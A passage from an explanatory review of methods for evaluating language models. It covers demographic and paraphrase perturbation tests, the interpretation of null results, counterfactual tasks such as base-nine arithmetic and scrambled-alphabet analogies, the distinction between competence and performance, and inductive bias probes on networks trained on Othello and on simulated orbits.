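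Both results are needed to trust the method, because the MedPerturb result alone could mean that the test is so strict that almost nothing passes, and the biographies result alone could mean that it is so lenient that any edit passes. Yang and colleagues also checked for both problems more directly. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger. When they made the patient a year older, only one of ten tests reached the 5% level, and only barely.

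These checks don't show how small an effect the MedPerturb tests could have detected. The biographies outnumber the MedPerturb cases by more than 40 to 1. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 cases, only one of the two edits, the gender edit or the paraphrase, flipped the answer. The gender edit would then need to flip roughly 12 more answers than the paraphrase to pass the lowered threshold. The divergences are more sensitive than counts of flipped answers, but they could still have missed a modest effect.

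The MedPerturb tests also measured how far the outputs moved but not in which direction. So did a similar re-analysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. On the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black rather than white raised the log-odds of a favourable "yes" by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 comparisons in the re-analysis passed the test against paraphrases. An average shift that large may reflect a consistent movement in one direction, which tests of distance alone can miss, so the failure of all 14 comparisons is weaker evidence against a demographic effect than it seems.

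### Is a paraphrase the right comparison?

Yang and colleagues accept that a paraphrase is only one possible baseline, so they also tried adding the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." As with the paraphrase, the gender edits showed no significant effect against this baseline, but many of the style edits did, including on the larger model. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the style result to the added sentence changing far fewer tokens than the style edits do. The conclusion about style therefore depends on which baseline the tester chooses.

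Matching paraphrases to edits by size didn't fully settle the question about style either. Among the edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 43 of 196 had a paraphrase within the intended half a point. The paraphrases for the other 153 all changed too little, which makes the targeted edits look somewhat more powerful than they are.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning. For the colorful version of the sneezing post, the matched paraphrase ended with a question about whether to "consider this urgent", which was not in the original. Even "fairly intense" arguably describes a worse ache than "somewhat intense". If a paraphrase changes the medical facts, the model's answer may reasonably change too, which inflates the baseline that the effect of the targeted edit has to exceed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their test conservative.

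*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation can distort the bias that testers measure in models acting as judges. The paper concedes that the errors might be exposing a bias that was already there. An edit that interacts with the factor under study, as these errors seem to, can't serve as a neutral baseline.

Some studies compare models with people. Gourabathina and colleagues kept only the cases where the majority of doctors gave the same advice before and after the edit. In these cases, the doctors' accuracy rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points after the edits, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. This is good evidence that the edits affected the models more than the doctors, but not that the models react to gender or tone in particular, because the study included no harmless paraphrases for comparison.

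Another option is to change a detail that should be irrelevant. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rank four identical applications under names that suggested different races. The models ranked them as equal every time, and did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed. The ties evidently had nothing to do with race in particular, though without that comparison they might have looked like fairness, or like models hiding a preference because they recognized the test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore had to vary the quality of the applications to learn anything from the rankings.

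### What a null result leaves open

"No significant difference" means that the data do not rule out zero, but they may not rule out an effect large enough to matter either. In the MedQA example, if we assume that 70 questions flipped both times, which is an invented figure, a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 15 fewer flips under the gender swap to 29 more. An excess of 29 would be about 3% of all the questions, which a hospital might care about. The null result also does not mean that the model is safe to consult, since a light paraphrase changed one diagnosis in seven.

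To claim that an effect is negligible, a tester has to choose in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then show that the data exclude it. Vohra and Ravikiran took their limit from Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid, where the largest ranking penalty was 0.067 places. With extra data on hiring, they could rule out a penalty above 0.052 places. In lending and medical triage, the smallest penalties they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so they could have missed a penalty as large as the one in Lukk's study.

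They also checked how sensitive their triage test was by planting effects of known size in the rankings. They measured a planted disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the smaller measurement was so uncertain that it was compatible with no effect.

A null result also applies only to the settings the tester used. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

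## Changing the rules of a task the model already knows

A *counterfactual task* is a familiar task with one of its usual assumptions replaced, such as addition in base nine instead of base ten. The prompt states the replacement. Unlike rewording a question, this is meant to change the right answer, so a model that keeps working under the old assumption gets the answer wrong, however well it did on the original task.

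In July 2023, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other language models on eleven tasks they had altered. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on ten of them when prompted to think step by step. Where a task was altered in several ways, the table usually includes only one version.

| Task | What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base nine replaces base ten | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
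| Work out a Python program's output | List positions count from one, not zero | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turn by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Card numbers follow a new matching rule | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
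| Decide whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Name a note in a famous melody | The melody is in an unusual key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Finger a guitar chord | The lowest string is a D | 42.5% | 25.8% | 100% |
| Write code that draws an object | The object is upside down | 86.0% | 52.0% | 87.0% |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | The word order is verb, object, subject | 76.0% | 70.0% | 99.0% |

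The eleventh task was writing Python programs. On the problems where it matters whether list indexes start at zero or one, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5%.

The last column addresses the possibility that the model misunderstood the new rule. A *comprehension check* is a much easier question that still has different answers under the two rules. For base nine, Wu and colleagues asked which number comes after a given one. For example, 20 comes after 18. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. GPT-4 always gave the correct starting squares, but its judgements of the openings were barely better than chance.

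### From a lower score to a conclusion

The usual argument from scores like these has three steps:

1. A general procedure would work about as well under the altered rule as under the usual one.
2. GPT-4 did much worse under the altered rule.
3. So GPT-4 was not using a general procedure.

Wu and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that the models relied at least partly on procedures tied to the usual conditions. This fits the results better. They chose base-nine sums for which the base-ten answer was always wrong, so a model that always added in base ten would have scored zero. GPT-4 scored 38.6%, so some of its ability to add carried over to base nine.

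Step 1 assumes that the model understood the new rule. In base nine, GPT-4 passed 90% of the checks for this. If it also misread the base in 10% of the sums, that would explain only about 10 of the 60 points it lost. The assumption is less safe for weaker models such as GPT-3.5, which passed 56% of the checks in base eleven, so its score of 2.7% on the sums is hard to interpret. A check can also be too easy, since a model may know where the bishops start and still lose track of them three moves later.

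Step 1 also assumes that the altered task is no harder, but the base-nine sums were slightly harder. Their answers have more digits on average, and every sum involves a carry, because sums without one have the same answer in both bases. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base ten involve no carry. But even if all of GPT-4's base-ten mistakes fell on sums with a carry, it would still have got more than 97% of those right. In base ten, it also got 83.4% of four-digit sums right, which usually need more carrying. So extra carrying explains little of the drop.

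The melody task is more open to this objection. A musician might recall a tune in its usual key and then shift the note into the new one, which takes one more step than the original task. Wu and colleagues accept this but add that relying on the usual key is itself a sign of a specialized method.

Comparing one altered rule with another avoids some of these problems. GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base eight and 74.0% in base sixteen, both of which programmers use, but 38.6% in base nine and 56.5% in base eleven, which hardly anyone uses. Base sixteen ought to be the hardest of the four because it needs six digits that base ten lacks. A general procedure would not be expected to do best there, whereas a model that learned from examples would do best in the bases it had seen most. The differences between these bases are therefore better evidence against a fully general procedure than the drop from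 base ten.

Step 2 depends on the prompt. With 16 worked examples before each question, GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4%, still below its 99.9% in base ten. This shows that the model could usually do the sums, but often didn't when the prompt only named the base.

The conclusion also depends on which alteration is tested. PaLM-2, a Google model, got 84% of the ordinary coordinate problems right, 91% with the compass turned by 180°, and only 38% with it turned by 90°. GPT-4 fell to 9% on the 180° version. Applying the three-step argument to that version alone would lead us to conclude that PaLM-2 had a general grasp of directions and GPT-4 did not.

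A model that uses a specialized procedure can also do well after the rules change. Suppose a model has memorized a logic puzzle about dogs, and the altered version replaces "dogs" with "headphones" to make the premises absurd. The model could swap the word back and recall the old answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that this helped the models on the logic task, where GPT-4's performance dropped relatively little. So the size of the drop doesn't prove whether a procedure is general or specialized.

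### What the wrong answers add

Two models can lose the same number of points for different reasons, and their wrong answers may show the reason for each. In base nine, for example, 25 + 38 is 64. A model that adds in base ten answers 63, while one that adds in base nine but makes mistakes in the last digit might answer 63 or 65.

Suppose two models each get 40 out of 100 such sums right. The first gives the base-ten answer in 58 of its 60 mistakes. The second is one too low in 30 of its mistakes and one too high in the other 30. Only the first shows a tendency to answer in base ten, while the second seems to use the right method but make errors in carrying it out.

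A single answer of 63 would not have shown whether the model made a slip or added in base ten out of habit, because the answer that is one too low is also the base-ten answer. The tester has to look at the whole pattern of answers, or choose sums where a slip and the habit give different answers.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics by *reinforcement learning*, which here means rewarding a model when its final answer is correct. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite problems so that each one stated a false mathematical rule, and counted an answer as correct only if it applied that rule. The model with 7 billion weights fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The model with 3 billion fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

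One rewritten problem changed the order of operations so that addition and subtraction came before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20 instead of 14. The model still used the usual order.

That response suggests a habit, but one response can't show how many of the other mistakes had the same cause. Some of the drop may also come from the problems being faulty or harder. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 93% to be unambiguous and 95% solvable, so faults probably explain only a few points of the drop. Nobody measured whether the rewritten problems were harder.

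A model that only recited the usual rules could hardly have got 41.2% under that scoring, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the model recites what it has memorized and doesn't reason. The figures also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness, because they come from comparing two sets of problems. Testing whether the training caused it would require comparing the models before and after reinforcement learning.

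### The scrambled alphabet

The longest argument over a counterfactual task is about a letter puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying analogy. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 letter puzzles like this one and three other kinds of analogy problem. On most kinds of letter puzzle, GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained specifically to do so.

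Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, first published in 2023, objected that letter puzzles appear on many web pages, so GPT-3 might have learned to solve them from its training text. They put the letters in a random order and gave the new alphabet in the prompt. Its first 14 letters were:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q a

They also moved letters two places instead of one. In this alphabet, x y l k changes to x y l b, so t n j r should change to t n j a.

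GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10% on four of the six types of puzzle: extending a sequence, replacing its last letter with a later one, replacing its first letter with an earlier one, and correcting the one wrong letter in a sequence. It did much better at deleting a repeated letter and at sorting, where the answer uses only letters already in the puzzle. A group of 121 students did well on all six types.

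Hodel and West also checked that GPT-3 could handle each change separately, but they used a low threshold, counting 30% of its original accuracy as a sign that it could process the new alphabet. A model that loses so much accuracy may have only partly understood what the alphabet was for.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made the test more systematic by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven alphabets for each number, and by adding alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared several models with children and adults on a smaller set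 of altered puzzles, and the models did poorly there too.

The gap narrowed on harder puzzles. When the solver also had to apply the pattern to something new, such as doubled letters instead of single ones, people averaged 35.8% and GPT-3 33.3%. People therefore handled a strange alphabet much better than the models did only when the analogy itself was easy.

Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension more strictly than Hodel and West did. They gave each model an altered alphabet and asked for the letter just after or just before another one. GPT-4 found the next letter every time. It found the previous letter 97% of the time when one of the two letters had moved, and every time otherwise. GPT-3 found the next letter 82% of the time when one of the two had moved. So GPT-4 could read the new alphabets, but these checks didn't explain why it couldn't use them in puzzles.

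### Was the puzzle testing analogy or counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting as well as analogy, because a solver working with an unfamiliar alphabet has to convert letters into positions by counting along a list, which language models are known to do badly.

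They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the task is to change k w b f in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position in the puzzle's alphabet, counting from zero. The first string was at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and the second at 12, 13, 14 and 17, so the last letter had moved two places. GPT-4 then moved f two places, from 6 to 8, which gave the correct answer, k w b t. The prompt hadn't mentioned code or positions.

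GPT-4 did about as well as people recruited online when it used code, and significantly worse when it didn't. Matching people did not require a high score, though. The error counts imply that GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles with one-place steps and 30 of 60 with two-place steps.

The errors give some support to the counting explanation. GPT-4 failed 9 of the 10 puzzles that asked it to extend a sequence by a two-place step. In those nine, it assumed the step was one place and didn't use code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly.

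But the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. They also asked the version with code again whenever it declined to answer. The improvement could have come from the code, the written reasoning, or both. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have helped separate the two effects.

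Lewis and Mitchell argue that the puzzles don't require counting. A solver can see that f comes next without knowing that b is the sixth letter of the scrambled alphabet. The solver only needs to see the alphabet and understand "the next letter", and GPT-4 had passed a check of finding the next letter almost perfectly. They also point out that code helped much less with repairing and sorting sequences. Even with code, GPT-4 got all 20 repair puzzles wrong.

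This answer works better for some puzzles than for others. Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles used one-place steps, where finding the next letter is enough, so difficulty with counting is a weak explanation for failing them. Hodel and West's puzzles used two-place steps, which a solver has to keep track of. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, note that people have to keep track too, but can do so easily by glancing back at the alphabet.

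Even for one-place steps, the puzzle involves more than the check, which requires only one letter. To solve the puzzle, a model must notice how the example changed, find the matching letter in another string, apply the change and write out the result. It might manage each part but fail to combine them when it has to answer at once.

Lewis and Mitchell also found a drop in accuracy that counting cannot explain. They used number puzzles in which the solver fills in the empty cell of a grid. In the original study, that cell was always at the bottom right. When they put it elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could identify the location of the empty cell in all nine positions. The drop may still have a cause unrelated to analogy. When the empty cell is at the end, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what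 a language model learns to predict, and moving the cell removes that advantage.

A further difficulty with the code experiment is that GPT-4 replaced the letters with their positions in the scrambled alphabet, which turned the puzzle into one about ordinary numbers, perhaps the most familiar sequence of all. The model that turns "headphones" back into "dogs" does something similar. GPT-4 made the translation unprompted, and recognising that it would help is arguably a sign of general reasoning. But a model that needs the translation doesn't handle a new order as easily as the old one.

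### Competence and performance

Both sides agree on GPT-4's scores but disagree about what ability can be inferred from them. Psychologists distinguish between *performance* and *competence*. Millière and Rathkopf define the first as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and the second as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or have the competence and still fail because of panic.

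Researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without competence, for instance by memorizing answers. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers are slower to accept that a model can fail despite having competence. One common cause of such failures is an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses arithmetic to distinguish auxiliary demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into stories adds an auxiliary demand, because the solver must also understand the story.

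Hu and Frank measured the effect of such demands by testing the same ability in two ways. For example, a tester can ask a model whether "Rachelle had bought that chair" or "Rachelle had bought that chairs" is more grammatical, or compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. The direct question requires the model to understand an instruction about grammar and answer in a set format, and models generally did worse on it. They also did worse at reasoning problems when they had to produce an answer than when the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed options.

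The gap between the two methods was larger for smaller or less trained models. A poor score from a small model is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks an ability than the same score from a large one. This applies to the small Qwen2.5 models, which had to learn a strange rule from the prompt and do the mathematics.

Comparisons with people raise the same issue, because people often get more help. Hodel and West showed their students an extra example to introduce the new alphabet, while GPT-3 got one sentence. Lewis and Mitchell tried a prompt that resembled the instructions for people, including the worked example, but the models did best with Hodel and West's shorter prompt.

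Millière and Rathkopf describe two more ways a competent model can fail. It may be unable to do enough computation, as when it has to answer without writing intermediate steps, or another process inside the network may interfere. Some small networks trained on a form of addition contain both a general method and memorized answers, and the memorized answers interfere with the results until further training removes them. If something similar happened in GPT-4, it could have had a general method of addition that a tendency to calculate in base ten often overrode. We can't tell from Wu and colleagues' scores whether it had such a method.

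Taken too far, this reasoning makes claims of competence impossible to refute, since a defender can always blame a failure on some demand. Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of the grammar test suggests that the demand must lower performance and must be separate from the ability in question. Researchers can test the first condition by removing the demand and seeing whether the score recovers. Webb and colleagues' experiment provides partial evidence that counting meets this condition, subject to the reservation about written reasoning.

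The real disagreement is over the second condition. If analogy means spotting that two changes are alike, then working out how far apart two letters are is a separate task, and a model may fairly leave it to code. Lewis and Mitchell think the puzzles are meant to test whether a solver can take an idea such as "next" and apply it to letters in an unfamiliar order. On that view, a model that can do so only by turning the letters into numbers lacks part of the ability. More data on accuracy won't settle this, because the two sides are measuring slightly different things.

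Millière and Rathkopf also warn against dismissing a method because people don't use it. A general method of addition is still general even if no human adds that way. But to count as general, a method must work beyond the familiar cases, and a new alphabet tests whether it does.

### High scores on a published test

Newer models have produced different results. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 puzzles each in Hodel and West's scrambled alphabet.

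| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps | Weakest puzzle type with two-place steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.17% | 97.33% | Extending, 93% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.50% | 85.33% | Repairing, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.67% | 76.00% | Sorting, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.33% | 62.67% | Repairing, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.67% | 29.50% | Repairing, 7% |

In an earlier study, people averaged 51.5% on the puzzles with two-place steps. Four of the models scored well above that, and GLM-5.3 scored well below it. The comparison is loose because it spans two studies and different groups of people have scored quite differently on these puzzles. Still, it is clearly no longer true that language models in general fail when the alphabet is scrambled.

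GPT-5.4 also did better with more reasoning effort, solving 89.33% of the one-place puzzles on the low setting and 99.17% on the high setting. This is consistent with the suggestion that earlier models had too little room to work through the puzzles, but doesn't prove it, because GPT-5.4 differs from GPT-4 in many other ways.

The very low scores for repairing sequences are hard to interpret because Long and colleagues counted only one answer to each puzzle as correct, and some puzzles have more than one reasonable answer. For example, if b f g h i changes to e f g h i in the ordinary alphabet, the solver might have to change h i r k l in the same way. The intended answer is h i j k l, which repairs the sequence. But a solver could also read the example as "replace the first letter with e" and answer e i r k l. GPT-4 with code failed all ten repair puzzles with two-place steps, but every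 answer it gave followed some valid rule of this sort. Qwen3.8-27B's 3% might therefore reflect a preference for another rule more than trouble with the alphabet. Sorting its wrong answers by the rule they follow would help distinguish these explanations.

High scores raise a different doubt, because this scrambled alphabet and the puzzles that Hodel and West made from it have been public since 2023. A model trained since then may have seen the alphabet many times, and could have memorized particular answers or learned this order as a second alphabet. It could also have been trained on so many scrambled alphabets that the task is no longer unusual for it.

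In 2024, Webb and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 had memorized the puzzles, because the version they used had training data from after the puzzles came out. They made a second scrambled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost equally well on it. An older GPT-4 without code, whose training data ended before the puzzles came out, did about as badly as the newer one. Both results are evidence against memorization in GPT-4, but they don't apply to models from 2026.

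Long and colleagues used only the published alphabet, which they list among the limits of their study. Two of their results are weak evidence that the models weren't simply recalling answers. The puzzles were equally public for all five models, yet GLM-5.3 failed most of those with two-place steps, so publication alone doesn't produce high scores. However, the companies may have trained their models on different data. Extra reasoning also helped GPT-5.4, and it should help little if the model were simply recalling answers, though a model can also use extra reasoning to check a half-remembered answer.

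A better test would use a new alphabet for every puzzle, which is easy because 26 letters can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁶ ways. If GPT-5.4 had memorized the published answers or the published order, its accuracy should fall on the new alphabets. If its accuracy stayed near 99%, GPT-5.4 would evidently have a method that works for alphabets it has never seen. The result still wouldn't show whether that method came from practice on similar puzzles or from a broader ability to reason by analogy. To tell these apart, the tester would have to change something that scrambled-alphabet puzzles normally keep the same, for example by using an alphabet that branches or runs in a circle.

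## Teaching the model new tasks and watching how it generalizes

A new alphabet or number base tests what a model does with its existing weights. Researchers can also *fine-tune* the model, which means changing its weights by training it a little further on a new task. They then look at how it handles cases where the new examples don't determine the answer.

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, and they can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. A researcher could train a network that has already learned to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far to answer 1 after one particular list. If the network bases its answers on the position, it should also answer 1 after any other list that leads to that position, but if it uses something else, such as the last few moves, it might not.

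In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a general test called the *inductive bias probe*. A learner's *inductive bias* is the kind of function it tends to learn when many functions fit its examples. This probe uses only the network's outputs, whereas the probes described earlier read its internals.

### How the test works

A *world model* here consists of a set of possible states and a rule $\phi$ that assigns each input $x$ to a state $\phi(x)$. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The test has four steps:

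1. Choose a world model to test for.
2. Make many small datasets that are consistent with it. For Othello, this means labelling each board 0 or 1 at random, so that two lists of moves leading to the same board always have the same label.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and compare their answers.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They measured whether the model's answers depend on the board at all, rather than accuracy, because the labels are random and a board left out of a dataset has no right answer.

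Their reasoning is based on the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Roughly, if every possible labelling were equally likely, no learning method would do better than another on unseen inputs. A method can do well on some kinds of labelling only if its guesses favour them. A network that had learned the rules of Othello in terms of boards should favour labellings that depend on the board.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the answer to input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and let $1(a,b)$ be 1 if $a$ and $b$ are equal and 0 otherwise. The *inductive bias towards respecting state* is

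$$\text{R-IB} = \operatorname{E}_{X_i,X_j,D}\big[1(\hat m_D(X_i),\hat m_D(X_j)) \mid \phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\big],$$

which is how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer. The *inductive bias towards distinguishing state* is

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\operatorname{E}_{X_i,X_j,D}\big[1(\hat m_D(X_i),\hat m_D(X_j)) \mid \phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\big],$$

which is how often two inputs in different states get different answers.

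Suppose inputs 1 and 2 share one state, inputs 3 and 4 share another, and a researcher fine-tunes four copies of a network.

| Copy | Answers to inputs 1 to 4 | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 0 1 1 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| C | 1 1 1 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| D | 0 0 1 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | | 6 of 8 | 8 of 16 |

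So R-IB is 0.75 and D-IB is 0.5.

A perfect learner, one that knew the states exactly, would average 1 on R-IB but only 0.5 on D-IB, because two different states have the same random label half the time. A learner that answered at random would average 0.5 on both, and one that always gave the same answer would get 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. D-IB alone therefore can't distinguish a perfect learner from a random one, and R-IB alone can't distinguish a perfect learner from one that never varies its answer.

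Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores before publishing them. In the caption of their results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Their appendix reverses these endpoints, probably by mistake, since they also write there that larger values mean a stronger bias towards the state. They give no formula, but doubling the raw D-IB, and doubling the raw R-IB and subtracting 1, would fit the caption and turn the scores in the example into 1 and 0.5. The published figures can't be raw scores, because one D-IB is 0.990, and with only two possible answers and many states, answers to different states can't differ much more than half the time.

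### Networks trained on Othello

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games. The RNN and the LSTM read moves one at a time and keep a running summary. The newer Mamba and Mamba-2 also keep a summary. The transformer, the design behind most language models, can refer directly to every earlier move. After training, each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99.2% of the time.

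They also trained the networks on a much simpler domain, which they call a lattice. A marker starts at one end of a line of positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays where it is. With five positions, the networks' top predictions were always legal.

For comparison, networks with random starting weights went through the same fine-tuning. Each cell in this table of rescaled scores gives the untrained network's score first, then the trained network's.

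| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346, 0.574 | 0.749, 0.803 | 0.228, 0.632 | 0.990, 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456, 0.782 | 0.718, 0.921 | 0.438, 0.563 | 0.681, 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268, 0.483 | 0.742, 0.677 | 0.708, 0.703 | 0.843, 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260, 0.571 | 0.771, 0.866 | 0.303, 0.682 | 0.929, 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244, 0.617 | 0.785, 0.864 | 0.468, 0.653 | 0.896, 0.694 |

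On the lattice of five positions, training raised R-IB for every network and D-IB for all but the transformer. The networks evidently learned something about position, though most were still far from 1 on at least one score. They did better on shorter lines.

The Othello results are odder, because training lowered D-IB for all five networks. This is partly because a network that answers at random gets a high D-IB, and the untrained RNN's scores of 0.228 and 0.990 are close to what random answers would produce. The RNN's R-IB rose sharply as its D-IB fell, but the transformer had no such gain. According to these scores, after training on 20 million games the transformer was no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

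Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. But another of their experiments suggests that training on Othello games taught the networks something useful about the board. They fine-tuned the networks to answer three questions about it, such as which colour has more discs. The transformer that had first trained on Othello games got this question right 95.6% of the time, and the one that hadn't got it right 75.4% of the time. All five networks did better on all three questions with the earlier training.

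They also report that networks with better probe scores did better on these questions. They summarize the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give its correlation with accuracy on the three questions as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but leave out the signs. All three correlations are negative when recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. Much of this is due to the untrained RNN, whose D-IB is so close to 1 that its ratio is about 23, while no other network's is above 5. The correlations are still negative without it. The probe scores, at least when summarized this way, did not predict which networks would learn facts about the board more easily.

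The choice of inputs also limits the Othello result. Two games that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well just by detecting that two lists contain the same moves. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of one another. The scores therefore describe the first ten moves of one family of openings and may not hold for the rest of the game.

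### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks generalized according to which next moves were legal, rather than according to the board itself. Different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a network trained only to predict moves can predict the next one without telling those boards apart.

They tested this by calculating D-IB separately for boards that allow the same moves and boards that allow different ones. If legal moves matter, D-IB should be lower for boards that allow the same moves, because the network would tend to give them the same answer. It was lower for every network. The transformer scored 0.458 on boards with the same moves and 0.625 on boards with different ones, and the RNN scored 0.521 and 0.798. In another experiment, they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The networks often got some squares wrong, but the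 incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

The way the networks learn is a plausible cause of this. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a transformer on Othello and separated the sources of the training signal that shaped its internal record of each square. The signal from predicting the next move clearly strengthened the record of squares that affect which moves are legal, but had no clear effect on the record of other squares. Those squares still received some signal, because they matter later in the game and because the network uses the same weights at every move. This would explain why the network's record of the board is uneven but not absent, and why researchers can read board positions from inside such networks.

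However, boards that allow the same moves may also look more alike than other boards. If so, a network that generalized by overall resemblance would produce the same gap in D-IB.

The rival explanation is easier to see on the lattice. With five positions, the marker can make the same moves from positions 2, 3 and 4, but not from the two ends. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are also close together, an average of 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for pairs that allow different moves. A network that treated nearby positions as similar would seem to be grouping them by legal moves. Comparing the pair 2 and 3 with the pair 1 and 2 would separate the explanations, because both pairs are one step apart but only the first allows the same moves. For Othello, a researcher could make the same comparison using pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares.

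### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

For the best-known use of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or about 20 billion tokens. Each training sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position.

The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems very accurately, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in positions that its predictions accounted for) above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed still.

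In Newton's mechanics, a planet's state consists of its position and velocity relative to its sun and the two masses, which together determine its next position. Two orbits almost never have exactly the same state, so R-IB and D-IB don't apply. Vafa and colleagues instead used a more general version of the probe, which checks whether orbits in similar states get similar answers across the fine-tuned copies. They compared the results with those of a reference learner given the true states. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

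They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave the network the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. A very simple method did well with the same labels when it was given the true states. It based each prediction on the two labelled points whose states were most similar.

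They fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force in thousands of solar systems, then used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law its predictions implied. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. The search found Newton's law all five times when they ran it on the reference method's predictions.

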